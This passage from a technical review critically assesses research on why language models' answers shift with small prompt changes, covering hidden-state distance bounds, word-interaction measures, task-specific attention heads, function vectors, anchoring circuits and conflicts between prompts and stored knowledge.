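The actual change in probability may be far smaller than the upper bound, because the Cauchy–Schwarz step ignores the angle between Δh and the gradient. This angle matters a great deal in high-dimensional spaces. With 3,000 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.02 in size. Suppose ‖Δh‖ is 70 and the gradient has length 0.1, a value invented for illustration. The bound on the change in log-probability is then 7, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of about 1,100. If the directions are unrelated, the log-probability changes by about 0.14, or about 15% in probability.

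In one of their own checks, Liu and Chu replaced the correct letter with a digit, which was not one of the options. The bound was higher for digits than for letters, but the actual change in log probability was much smaller.

The rise across layers is also hard to interpret. Each pair of prompts has only one Δ log π, regardless of layer. If the bound holds at an early layer, a larger bound at a later layer adds no information and doesn't show that sensitivity builds up between the two layers.

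‖Δh‖ may grow partly because the vectors themselves get longer. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the residual stream tends to lengthen with depth unless the layers' additions systematically point against what is already there. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out a simple case. If L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is L, so its length is about √L. If two vectors stay 30 degrees apart while each grows from length 10 to length 135, the distance between them grows about thirteenfold, from 5.2 to 70.

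Liu and Chu avoided this problem in their image classifier by scaling every vector to length 1 before measuring distances. Vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the figure of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and the contrast between a network that clusters and one that disperses is based on two different measures. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that residual stream vectors have very similar lengths across inputs and differ mainly in direction, which makes comparisons within a single layer more reliable. The objection therefore applies less to the ranking of typos above paraphrases than to the growth from 0 to 70.

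The objection also weakens the bound less than it weakens ‖Δh‖. If every vector at a layer became twice as long and the later layers adjusted to match, ‖Δh‖ would double and the gradient would halve, so their product would stay the same. Something similar seems to happen in the Pythia and GPT-2 models, where ‖Δh‖ drops suddenly at certain layers and the gradient jumps at the same layers.

### When the straight-line approximation fails

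The expansion is reliable only for small Δh, and a distance of 70 may not be small. Researchers use the same first-order formula in attribution patching, which estimates a component's effect from the gradient and takes less compute than the method it replaces, activation patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared these estimates with the true effects in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most influential components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 20% for two tasks and 53% for a test of factual recall.

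Zhang and Wang usually changed a single token or swapped a name, and they patched one component at a time, whereas a new template changes many tokens and Δh combines the effects of all the components before it. In a name-swapping task on Pythia-410M, even their small change was too large for the expansion. Adding the second-order term, which should improve the estimate, raised the error from 22% to 47%. Liu and Chu also tested Pythia-410M.

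*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) notes that first-order estimates perform particularly poorly in the residual stream and identifies layer normalisation as a source of error. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard length, so changing the vector's original length has no effect on what comes next, and the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero.

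A network's output can also change in steps. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved gradually from one prompt's vector to another's and measured the output along the way. The output hardly changed within wide regions but changed sharply at the boundaries between them. Two equivalent prompts could therefore be far apart inside one region and get the same answer, or close together on either side of a boundary and get different ones. The slope at h₀ reveals neither case. Liu and Chu acknowledge that their linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add higher-order terms.

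### Templates move logits more than questions do

In a separate test, Liu and Chu used the template and the question to predict the next token's logit, then calculated how much of the variance each explained. The template explained more than the question in every model except the two smaller GPT-2 models. Liu and Chu call this counterintuitive because the question should determine the answer.

This is less surprising given how the templates end. Four of the twelve end with "Answer:", after which a letter is a likely continuation. Others end with the text of the last option, after which a letter is unlikely. In an invented example, the letters A to D might have probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 5% after the first kind of ending, and 0.6%, 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.05% after the second. Every log probability is 4.6 lower after the second, but the gaps between them are the same and the model still ranks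 A first. Logits are a further complication, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

A template effect shared by all options adds to the variance without changing the answer. For an answer to flip, the template must move one option relative to another, and do so on some questions but not others. A regression with one term for the template and one for the question leaves that kind of effect in the residual. The regression would be a more informative test if it predicted the logit margin between two options.

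### Overwriting the hidden state

The steering test mentioned earlier is Liu and Chu's most direct evidence. They ran one prompt, replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the vector from the other prompt, and let the remaining layers continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average size of Δ log π without any replacement was 2.49, which corresponds to a factor of about 12 in the probability of the correct letter. Replacing the vector a quarter of the way through the network lowered the average to 1.66, compared with 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three-quarters. The pattern held in all 11 models and on all four benchmarks, and Liu and Chu take it as confirmation that ‖Δh‖ causes sensitivity.

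However, the replacement also removes whatever a few components had written into the vector, so the drop does not show that distance is the cause. Any account of prompt sensitivity would also predict a larger drop at deeper layers. If Liu and Chu had replaced the vectors at every position in the prompt, the remaining computation would have been identical in both runs and the gap would have been exactly zero. A gap remained, which implies that they replaced the vector at only one position, presumably the last. Later layers could still bring in information from the other positions, where the prompts differed. Replacing the vector at a deeper layer leaves fewer layers to do this, and replacing it after the final layer makes the gap zero by construction.

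A more selective version could test the role of distance by removing only the part of Δh along the gradient, one direction among thousands, and leaving the rest. If sensitivity fell about as much as before, the distance itself would not be the cause.

### Breaking an answer into interactions

Qin and colleagues start with how the words in a question combine. In their example, "He is a green hand", the phrase "green hand" means a beginner, which neither word suggests alone. They call such a joint effect an interaction and measure it by masking words, that is, replacing them with a special token that carries no meaning.

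Let v be the model's score for the correct next token, defined as log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the token's probability. Suppose the correct token is "beginner" and the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Words left unmasked | Score v |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| "green" | 0.3 |
| "hand" | 0.2 |
| "green" and "hand" | 2.0 |

The interaction of the pair is what remains after subtracting the separate effects: 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.0 = 1.5. For any set of words S, the general formula is

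I_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) · v(S′)

The sum runs over every subset S′ of S, and v(S′) is the score when only the words in S′ remain visible. The number of words in S, written |S|, is the interaction's order. Qin and colleagues also use a second kind of interaction that takes effect when any one of its words is present. They fit the split between the two kinds so that as few interactions as possible have large values.

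Adding up the interactions recovers the model's score exactly, for the full question and for every masked version of it. This holds for any function of the words, even a table of random numbers, because there are as many interactions as masked versions to fit. It therefore does not guarantee, as Qin and colleagues say it does, that interactions faithfully describe the model's inference. Their finding that few interactions are large is more informative. The top 3% to 5% were enough to reproduce the scores closely, although for a question with 13 words, 3% of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 interactions of the two kinds is still about 490.

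### How stable the interactions are

The tests used five templates that differed only in details such as "Answers" or "ANSWERS", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". For each question, Qin and colleagues scaled the interactions by size, kept those above a threshold of 0.1 under at least one of two templates, and calculated

IPS = average of |I − I′| / [(|I| + |I′|)/2]

IPS stands for interaction-based prompt sensitivity. I and I′ are the values of one interaction under the two templates. The average covers the retained interactions, the template pairs and the questions. An unchanged interaction scores 0, one that doubles scores 0.67, and one that changes sign always scores 2, the maximum.

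Across 50 open models, IPS ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Models with higher IPS gave the same answer across templates less often. When the answer changed, about half of the large interactions switched sign, and only 3% to 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

Signs would also disagree half the time if the interactions under the two templates were unrelated. But this rate could overstate the disorder, because it counts interactions that shrink to just past zero along with those that strongly reverse. In one example, the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, which counts as a reversal even though the interaction mostly disappeared. If many large interactions shrink to near zero under the second template, the small values left over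 will be negative about as often as positive.

The finding about unchanged answers needs similar care. A 13-word question has 8,192 masked versions, only one of which is the question a user would type. The interactions depend on the model's scores for all the others, many of which are just scattered words among mask tokens. A template could change the model's response to these fragments without affecting its response to the real question. Qin and colleagues describe the finding as hidden instability in the model's reasoning, and it may be, but it could also be instability on inputs that never occur in use. Some variation could also come from fitting the split between the two kinds of interaction separately for each template.

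### Four factors that reduce sensitivity

IPS was lower in almost all instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, and it fell with model size within a series. It was generally lower in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, than in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. For example, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 1.48, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 3 billion parameters at a time, scored 1.58. Adding solved examples to the prompt also lowered IPS, and the first example usually caused the largest drop. However, the prompts with examples also began with an instruction to reply with a single letter, which the templates without examples lacked, so the first example may not account for the whole drop.

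Studies of models' answers conflict with two of these results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reviews evidence that instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves most prompt sensitivity in place, and that increasing model size does not remove it. In one of the studies it cites, the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to 0.156 for the 70-billion one. Qin and colleagues found that IPS fell from 1.69 to 1.43 between Llama 2 models of the same two sizes. The prompts and tasks differed, so both results can be right, but IPS cannot simply be used as a measure of how often users see a different answer.

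The distances that Liu and Chu rely on also disagree with IPS. Qin and colleagues measured the distance between final-layer vectors under different templates for 15 pairs of base and tuned models, and found that tuning reduced it in only nine. For Mixtral-8x7B, tuning brought the vectors slightly closer but made their directions less alike. Qin and colleagues conclude that distance is too crude a measure. Their argument is partly circular because they judge distance by whether it reproduces a trend they found with IPS. However, the conflict between distance and direction does not depend on IPS.

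### Why complex interactions are less stable

Qin and colleagues divided interactions into low, middle and high order, which for a 13-word question means sets of 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 13 words. High-order interactions were the most sensitive to the template and low-order ones the least. All four factors helped mainly by stabilising the low-order interactions and had little effect on the high-order ones. The same patterns appeared on open-ended tasks and with paraphrased instructions.

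Some of this pattern follows from the formula for interactions rather than from how models handle complexity. The formula adds and subtracts 2ᵏ scores for an interaction between k words. If a template shifts each score by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, the interaction shifts by about σ√(2ᵏ), which is 2σ for two words and 32σ for ten. High-order interactions would then be less stable even if the template disturbed every masked version of the question equally.

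Earlier work on other networks supports the same conclusion. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, showed that under a simple kind of random input noise, an interaction's variance grows roughly exponentially with its order. Their experiments on image and tabular data confirmed this, and high-order interactions also switched sign more often under adversarial changes to the inputs. In partial reply, *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) found that the ratio of noise to signal in the input was about the same for all orders, and concluded that extra input noise does not explain the poor stability of high-order interactions. This does not address errors that build up when the formula combines thousands of output scores.

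Almost any disturbance would produce the order result, so it is weak evidence about mechanisms. The effect of the four factors on low-order interactions is more informative, because the arithmetic alone would not make tuning or scale help one group more than another. But when noise dominates the high-order group, a real improvement there would be hard to detect.

### Diffuse or structured, and which wrong answer appears

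A small set of large interactions that change between templates is compatible with competition between a few mechanisms, but also with instability spread across many components. Interactions are relations between words in the prompt, while mechanism competition concerns components of the network. A single head could produce the joint effect of "NOT" and "eggs", or hundreds of components could each contribute a little to it.

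The way the interactions change would be better evidence. If a template weakens one head that handles negation, interactions containing "NOT" should weaken together across many questions. If instability is spread through the whole model, the interactions that change should have little in common from one question to the next. Researchers could also patch a few heads from one template's run into the other's and check whether the original interactions return. Yang and colleagues' lexical task heads would be natural candidates for this test.

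In the example with "NOT", the question asks which animal does not lay eggs, and the options are chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles. When "Answers" became "ANSWERS", the model switched from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction between "NOT" and "dogs" collapsed. A supporter of mechanism competition would say that the association with egg-laying determined the answer once the negation weakened. That account predicts that the model's wrong answers to many negated questions would be right without the "NOT".

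"Chickens" may already have been the second most likely answer under the first template. If so, diffuse instability explains the switch equally well. "Chickens" is also option A, so a general bias toward the first letter could produce the same error. A fair test would record the second most likely answer beforehand, shuffle the options, and check whether the type of error still predicts the new answer.

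Neither study's main measure can settle this. The score v tracks only the correct answer, so it shows that support for "dogs" fell but not which rival gained. Liu and Chu's bound takes an absolute value, which discards the direction of the change. Their expansion can recover the direction if the logit margin m between two options replaces log π. The sign of the estimate ∇m · Δh then shows which option gains. Δh is the sum of the differences in what each earlier component wrote under the two templates, so the estimate splits into one term per component. These terms would show whether the same few components account for most of the change on new questions.

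## The view that representations of different tasks compete

Yang and colleagues attribute prompt sensitivity to particular attention heads. They argue that these heads carry the model's representation of the task it has to perform, and that different prompts for the same task activate them to different degrees. If the signal is too weak, the model produces a competing response, which may be a loose association with the words of the question or the answer to a different task that the prompt also suggests.

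They tested 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, forming a plural or translating a word into French. For each task they wrote five or six instructions and built few-shot prompts that varied in the number and choice of examples. The figures below come mainly from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 attention heads.

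### Heads that name the task

To find lexical task heads, the researchers used the logit lens to identify the ten words each head's output promoted most. They checked these against a list of terms describing each task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. A head counts as a lexical task head for a prompt if at least one of its ten words is on the list, and for a prompting style if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

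The rule is lenient enough to include a head that promoted "itself", "similar", "thing", "closely" and "different" for the prompt "A synonym for artistic is". But chance would produce far fewer matches. If a head promoted ten random tokens from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000, one of them would match a list of 20 terms on about 0.16% of prompts. The exact choice of terms also mattered little, since lists written by three commercial language models yielded comparable heads.

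Head 25 in layer 16 seems to indicate what kind of answer a prompt requires, though some of the other heads might simply copy a word from the prompt. Head 25 promotes "cities" after "The capital city of Japan is", which contains "city", but also after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", where no such word appears. On prompts about who makes a product, it promotes "companies".

Retrieval heads promote the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". Yang and colleagues identified them by the same rule, but used the correct answer instead of the list of terms. They propose that the two kinds of head work in sequence. The word "Japan" brings up many associations, including "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos", and the signal from the lexical task heads helps the retrieval heads select the one the task requires.

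When the model answered correctly, instructions and few-shot prompts shared on average 73% of a task's lexical task heads. Similar tasks also shared many heads, but unrelated tasks mostly used different ones.

### Patching the task signal into another prompt

To test whether a head does different jobs under different prompts, Yang and colleagues patched activity from one prompt to another. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, which keeps what the prompts have in common and reduces the influence of individual answers. They then ran a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which specifies no task, and replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with these averages, scaled by various factors. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the averages came from few-shot prompts or from any of five instructions.

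A control experiment replaced the output of the same heads with their average output on a related task, such as naming Japan's currency. This did not have the same effect on naming capitals, so the content of the heads' output matters, not just the disturbance of replacing it. Because the control used the same heads, it doesn't show whether patching other heads would work as well.

The patched heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, and 12% to 50% on three two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park lies. For some tasks, most of the representation is probably outside these heads. Yang and colleagues call their account partial and note that the logit lens would miss heads that encode a task in a form that does not decode to words. All of their main tasks have simple verbal descriptions, so the method may work less well on abstract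 tasks.

Multiplying the averages makes the results harder to interpret. In a test on programming problems, amplifying the heads for "Python" by a moderate factor made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time. In the published example, the model kept writing JavaScript at a factor of 1. At a factor of 6, it wrote "Python" in a comment, then Python code in further comments. At a factor of 10, it only repeated "Python". The output of these heads decodes to that word, so part of the effect may come from making the model write "Python", which Python code would naturally follow.

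### Weaker signals when the answer is wrong

Prompts that led to correct answers tended to activate more lexical task heads, and the heads' output vectors were longer on average. Both also increased with the number of examples in a few-shot prompt. In 14 of the 17 tasks, prompts with longer output vectors tended to have higher accuracy. These correlations fit the account, but anything else that grows with the number of examples would also correlate with accuracy. Vector length is also only a rough measure of a task signal, because it does not indicate which words the vector promotes.

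An intervention provides stronger evidence. The researchers took prompts that the model had answered incorrectly and replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts, which corrected some of the answers. But every answer in this set started out wrong, so accuracy could not fall. It would be useful to know how many correct answers the same amplification makes wrong. The test also needs a control, such as equally large averages from a related task, because any large enough change to the outputs can flip an answer when two candidates are nearly tied.

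Amplification also caused more retrieval heads to promote the correct answer and increased how much they added to its logit. Some of this is unavoidable, because an answer that becomes the model's top choice must have gained support from some component. But the lexical task heads mainly promote words such as "city" rather than "Tokyo", so much of the gain probably came from later components, and the retrieval heads are good candidates.

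### The missile and the Bluesmobile

Active competition between tasks is a further claim. Yang and colleagues began with this few-shot prompt:

"Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:"

The intended task is to name the producer of each product. In the second example, the product is the Hwasong-6 missile, and North Korea is both its producer and its country of origin, so the example also fits the task of naming a product's country. For the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model answered "America" instead of the expected "Dodge".

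The researchers compared prompts containing this example with control prompts that asked about the same products after the same number of examples, but used clearer examples, such as "Gmail: Google". The ambiguous prompts activated fewer product–producer heads, and activated them less strongly, while the product–country heads were more active. Mechanism competition predicts both differences.

A similar pattern appeared in a task with lists of numbers. The examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4 show that the model should pick the even number. If the second example becomes [4, 3] → 4, the rule "pick the first number" fits just as well. The model chose the even number 94% of the time after the clear examples and 0% of the time after the ambiguous ones. Random guessing between the two numbers would give about 50%, so the model erred consistently, presumably by picking the first number.

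The heads for the even-number rule are harder to interpret because they promote "pair", "two" and "duo", which may describe the two-number lists rather than the rule. But fewer of these heads were active on the ambiguous prompts, which also contained two-number lists, so the list format cannot fully explain their activity.

In both tests, the examples changed the information in the prompt, so neither is a clean case of prompt sensitivity. Picking the first number is a reasonable response to the ambiguous lists. "America" is more clearly a mistake, because "Siri: Apple" does not fit the product–country task. Still, an evaluator who draws examples at random from a dataset could easily include one like the missile example without noticing, and would then see an unexplained drop in accuracy.

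Both tests also measured the rival heads without changing their activity, and Yang and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory. The next step would be to switch off the product–country heads on the ambiguous prompts and see whether "Dodge" returns more often than after switching off other heads.

### A weak signal is not the same as a strong rival

A model can give the wrong answer because support for the right answer falls or because support for a rival answer rises. The invented numbers below illustrate how either change could switch the model's answer from "Dodge" to "America", assuming for simplicity that the effects of the two sets of heads can be added together.

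| Effect on the margin of "Dodge" over "America" | Clear prompt | Target weakens | Rival strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product–producer heads | +2.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Product–country heads | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Everything else | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Logit margin | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In both cases, adding 0.5 to the effect of the product–producer heads would restore "Dodge", and so would subtracting 0.5 from the effect of the product–country heads. A successful repair therefore does not show what went wrong. To find out, researchers have to compare the activity of both sets of heads on the clear prompt and the failing one.

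Yang and colleagues have fairly broad evidence that the representation of the target task weakens. This evidence covers most of the 17 tasks and includes interventions, although the controls could be better. Their evidence that the representation of a competing task strengthens comes from two sets of deliberately ambiguous prompts. Both changes may occur together, as they seem to in the missile example.

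Mechanism competition requires identifiable components on both sides, so the weak-signal claim does not by itself amount to it. Yang and colleagues describe the correct task's signal as often losing to background noise. For instance, the model sometimes answers the Bluesmobile question with "The Blues Brothers", a free association rather than the product of a known rival task. Here, a small set of heads may carry the correct task while support for the wrong answer is spread across the network. This would combine part of the competition view with part of the diffuse-instability view.

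### Instructions and examples also use different heads

Other research, based on function vectors, suggests that instructions and examples have less in common than the 73% overlap implies. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced these vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task shown in a few-shot prompt. Adding this vector to the model's activity on an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task.

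The method selects heads by their effect, not by the words they promote. Researchers first record each head's average output on normal few-shot prompts. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "Japan" might go with "Paris", which removes most of the information about the task. They run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages this score over 37 tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

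Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with unrelated text of similar probability or with instructions for another task. Adding the resulting vectors to prompts without instructions raised the best models' accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

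They then compared the 20 highest-scoring heads for instructions with the 20 highest for examples. The two sets shared seven heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Two random sets of 20 from 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average, so four (20%) is well above chance but far below 73%. The heads for instructions also had smaller individual effects, which suggests that the model uses more heads to infer a task from instructions than from examples.

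The two overlap figures may be compatible because the studies select heads differently. Yang and colleagues include any head that passes a low threshold for one task, whereas Davidson and colleagues take the 20 heads with the largest average effects across tasks. Yang and colleagues also compared their lexical task heads with function-vector heads and found that the two sets were largely separate. A prompt may therefore activate some heads that serve both styles and others that depend on the style.

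Two explanations remain for the difference in accuracy between an instruction and a few-shot prompt. The shared heads may be less active with one of them, or the heads specific to one style may be less effective. Davidson and colleagues found that adding both vectors together usually helped more than adding either alone, as if each supplied something the other lacked. But for some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the gain may come from adding a larger vector. *The Geometry of Prompting* finds that prompting methods with similar performance can rely on distinct internal mechanisms, and reports evidence that tasks can interfere with each other's representations.

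The evidence for shared heads looks stronger when the prompts are two wordings of the same instruction. Davidson and colleagues identified nearly the same top heads with short instructions as with long ones. Activity in the heads common to both styles was also more similar between two kinds of instruction than between instructions and examples. They caution that although their method did not find a common task representation, this does not prove that none exists.

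Punctuation might affect the task signal as well. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors at different tokens of a few-shot prompt and found that they tended to work only when taken from the colons before the answers. This might help explain why removing a colon can change accuracy so much. But a model may form the same representation at whatever token replaces the colon, so the hypothesis needs a direct test on matched templates.

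### Several tasks at once

Competition between tasks requires a model to represent more than one of them at the same time. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, tested this by mixing examples of different tasks in one prompt. In one case, Llama-3 70B saw sums with answers written as numerals or in English, French or Spanish, and then had to complete "91 + 83 →". It gave the correct sum in the four forms probabilities of about 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. The researchers call this task superposition and describe it with an approximate formula:

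P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over the possible tasks. Each task yields an answer, and the prompt determines how much weight that task gets. Greedy decoding returns only the most probable answer, so a modest change in the weights can replace one complete answer with another. Sampling doesn't blend the answers either, because once the model has written the first token of one answer, it usually continues with that task.

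Xiong and colleagues also found signs of this mixture inside Llama-3 8B. They extracted task vectors, which are close relatives of function vectors, from single-task and mixed-task prompts. The vectors for mixed prompts lay between those for the single tasks, at positions that matched the proportion of examples from each task. When the researchers patched in weighted averages of two single-task vectors, the model gave substantial probability to both tasks' answers. But it also gave more probability to irrelevant outputs than it did with real mixed prompts, so averaging vectors does not fully explain the effect.

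A model can divide probability between tasks without having been trained on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on prompts that each contained examples of a single task, such as returning the second of eight characters. When they later mixed examples of two of these tasks in equal proportions, the model gave each task's answer a probability of roughly 50%. These experiments make it plausible that tasks compete in transformers generally. They do not show that an ordinary paraphrase changes how much weight a model gives each task, because the mixed prompts explicitly include several tasks.

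### Prompts as evidence for a task

The weights can also be treated as beliefs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model a prompt as evidence for one concept over another, where a concept might be a task or a personality. By Bayes' rule, the log of the odds after seeing the prompt equals the log of the prior odds plus a term for the evidence. Their full formula is

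log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the prior odds, N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much the examples count. The exponent makes each example count for less than the one before. The last term covers activation steering, in which researchers add a vector for the concept to the residual stream with strength m.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering (the values are invented). With 9 examples the log odds are −4 + 3 = −1, and the new concept has a probability of 27%. With 16 examples the probability is 50%, and with 25 it is 73%. The evidence grows smoothly, but the most likely answer switches at 16 examples. A paraphrase that shifted the log odds slightly would matter most near this point.

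Bigelow and colleagues tested the model mainly on questions about personality. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of answers that matched a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and then asked whether it would make certain statements. They fitted the four constants to data from some steering strengths and predicted behaviour at others. The predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98.

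The formula fits impressively well for one so short, but it fits averages over many questions better than the raw data. Averaging would hide the irregular changes in individual answers that prompt sensitivity involves. The study also varied the number of examples and the strength of steering, not the wording of an instruction, and it considered only two concepts at a time.

The belief account and the account based on heads are best seen as the same idea at two levels. In the personality test, each concept corresponds directly to "Yes" or "No" on a given question, so the "belief" is the logit margin. The formula describes how the margin changes with the prompt, and lexical task heads are one way the model might compute it. Yang and colleagues also make this connection, noting that the heads become more active with more examples.

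However, the formula doesn't specifically support the idea that a small set of heads supplies the evidence, because thousands of components could each add a little and produce the same curve. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how models implement the update, although they found that steering usually worked in only one layer or a few. Researchers could connect the formula to the heads more closely by checking whether the activity of the lexical task heads rises in proportion to N^(1−α), as the evidence term does, and whether suppressing those heads moves the crossover by a predictable number of examples.

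The Bluesmobile prompt is harder to explain by simply counting the evidence for each task. "Siri: Apple" fits the product–producer task but not the product–country task. "Hwasong-6: North Korea" fits both if a state can count as a producer, so together the examples favour "Dodge". The answer "America" suggests that the language model started with a bias towards countries, did not treat North Korea as a producer, or gave the last example extra weight. A belief model can fit any of these explanations if its constants are changed, but it does not predict which is right.

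### How an irrelevant number shifts an answer

Anchoring is a second prompt effect that researchers have traced through the network. It is the tendency, found in both people and language models, for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards itself. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how anchors shift a model's probabilities and how much of the shift comes from the part of the prompt that contains the number, but did not study the model's internal components.

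In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied anchoring in four Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options and put a sentence about a slot machine before each one. The sentence contained a low number, a high number or, as a control, a string of Xs with the same number of tokens. This setup is closer to prompt sensitivity than the ambiguous examples, because the slot machine has no bearing on the question.

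In every model, the anchor reduced the average logit margin between the correct option and the option equal to the anchor. In one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the low anchor was 15, so the margin was the difference between the logits of the labels for 27 and 15. The reduction ranged from 0.12 for the base Llama model with low anchors to 7.10 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model with high anchors. The shift therefore has a predictable direction, which competition between mechanisms requires but diffuse instability alone does not predict.

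The effect depended on the number of options. With nine options, low anchors lowered the tuned Qwen model's estimates and high anchors raised them on 66% of the questions, but with two options this happened on only 2%. The results may not apply to questions where the model writes its own number.

To find the pathways, Owusu and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the change in the margin. They then ran the control prompt, kept the activity in the highest-ranked connections, and replaced everything else with activity from the anchored prompt. They scored the result by

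faithfulness = (margin with the kept circuit − anchored margin) / (control margin − anchored margin)

If the control margin is 2.0, the anchored margin is 0.5 and the kept circuit gives 1.7, faithfulness is 0.8. Keeping the top 5% of connections gave faithfulness between 0.41 and 1.07, while random sets of the same size gave almost exactly 0. Ranking connections also recovered the effect with a smaller share of the network than ranking whole components did. A head may send relevant information to one later component and irrelevant information to another, which a list of important heads would not show.

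The circuits were partly stable across prompts. Those for low and high anchors shared 66% to 71% of their top connections, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor recovered, on average, 72% to 99% of the effect of the other. Transfer between a base model and its instruction-tuned version was less reliable. With low anchors, the base Qwen model's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92, but the tuned model's circuit scored only 0.29 when Owusu and colleagues tested it in the base model. The two circuits shared nearly two-thirds of their connections, so overlap alone does not reliably predict whether a circuit will work elsewhere.

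These circuits are also large. Llama's 1,024 heads form about 500,000 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, so a circuit with 5% of the connections has at least 25,000 of them. With 1% of the connections, circuits found for one kind of anchor recovered only 3% to 37% of the effect of the other. The effect follows a consistent route through the network, but that route involves more than a few components.

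The results also do not separate two rival mechanisms. The margin falls if the anchor gains support, the correct answer loses support, or both happen, and Owusu and colleagues ranked connections by their effect on the margin as a whole. With nine options, researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing the logits of the correct option and the anchor separately with the average of the other seven, then tracing the connections that affect each.

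## Competition between the prompt and stored knowledge

Knowledge conflicts, in which the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training, make competing mechanisms easier to separate because researchers know in advance where each answer comes from. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models the false statement "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model that answers "London" has copied the city from the prompt, while one that answers "Warsaw" has used its parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights during training, because "Warsaw" does not appear in the prompt.

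Earlier research had studied copying and recall separately. Copying relies largely on attention heads called induction heads. When a phrase recurs, these heads attend to its first occurrence and make the token that followed it more likely. In recall, feed-forward layers early in the network add facts about Poland to the vector at the word "Poland", and later attention heads carry the relevant fact to the position where the answer will appear.

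The experiment shows competition only if the model knows the true answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) extended it to 31 models and six kinds of fact, and also tested each model without the false statement. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of a single book, so when they repeated a false author, no stored answer was competing with the prompt. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters knew 85% or more of them.

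### A few heads with large effects

Yu and colleagues made 62,992 prompts by pairing each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of the others. Pythia-1.4B gave the false capital in the prompt 26% of the time and the true one 43% of the time. It gave the true capital more often for countries that appeared more often in its training data.

They then looked for the heads responsible by calculating, for each head h,

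Δₕ = logitₕ(false answer) − logitₕ(true answer)

Here logitₕ is the head's direct contribution to an answer's logit. A positive Δₕ means the head favours the false answer. The logit margin is a sum of terms of this kind.

One head in layer 15 consistently favoured the true answer. When Yu and colleagues multiplied its value vectors, which carry the information it moves, by −0.7, false answers rose from 26% to 86.2% and true ones fell from 43% to 4%. (The paper's abstract gives 88% for the false answers.) The negative factor reverses the head's effect instead of just removing it. If the head normally adds 1.0 to the margin of "Warsaw" over "London", it now subtracts 0.7, a change of 1.7. The experiment therefore shows that this head can control the answer, but it exaggerates how much the head normally contributes.

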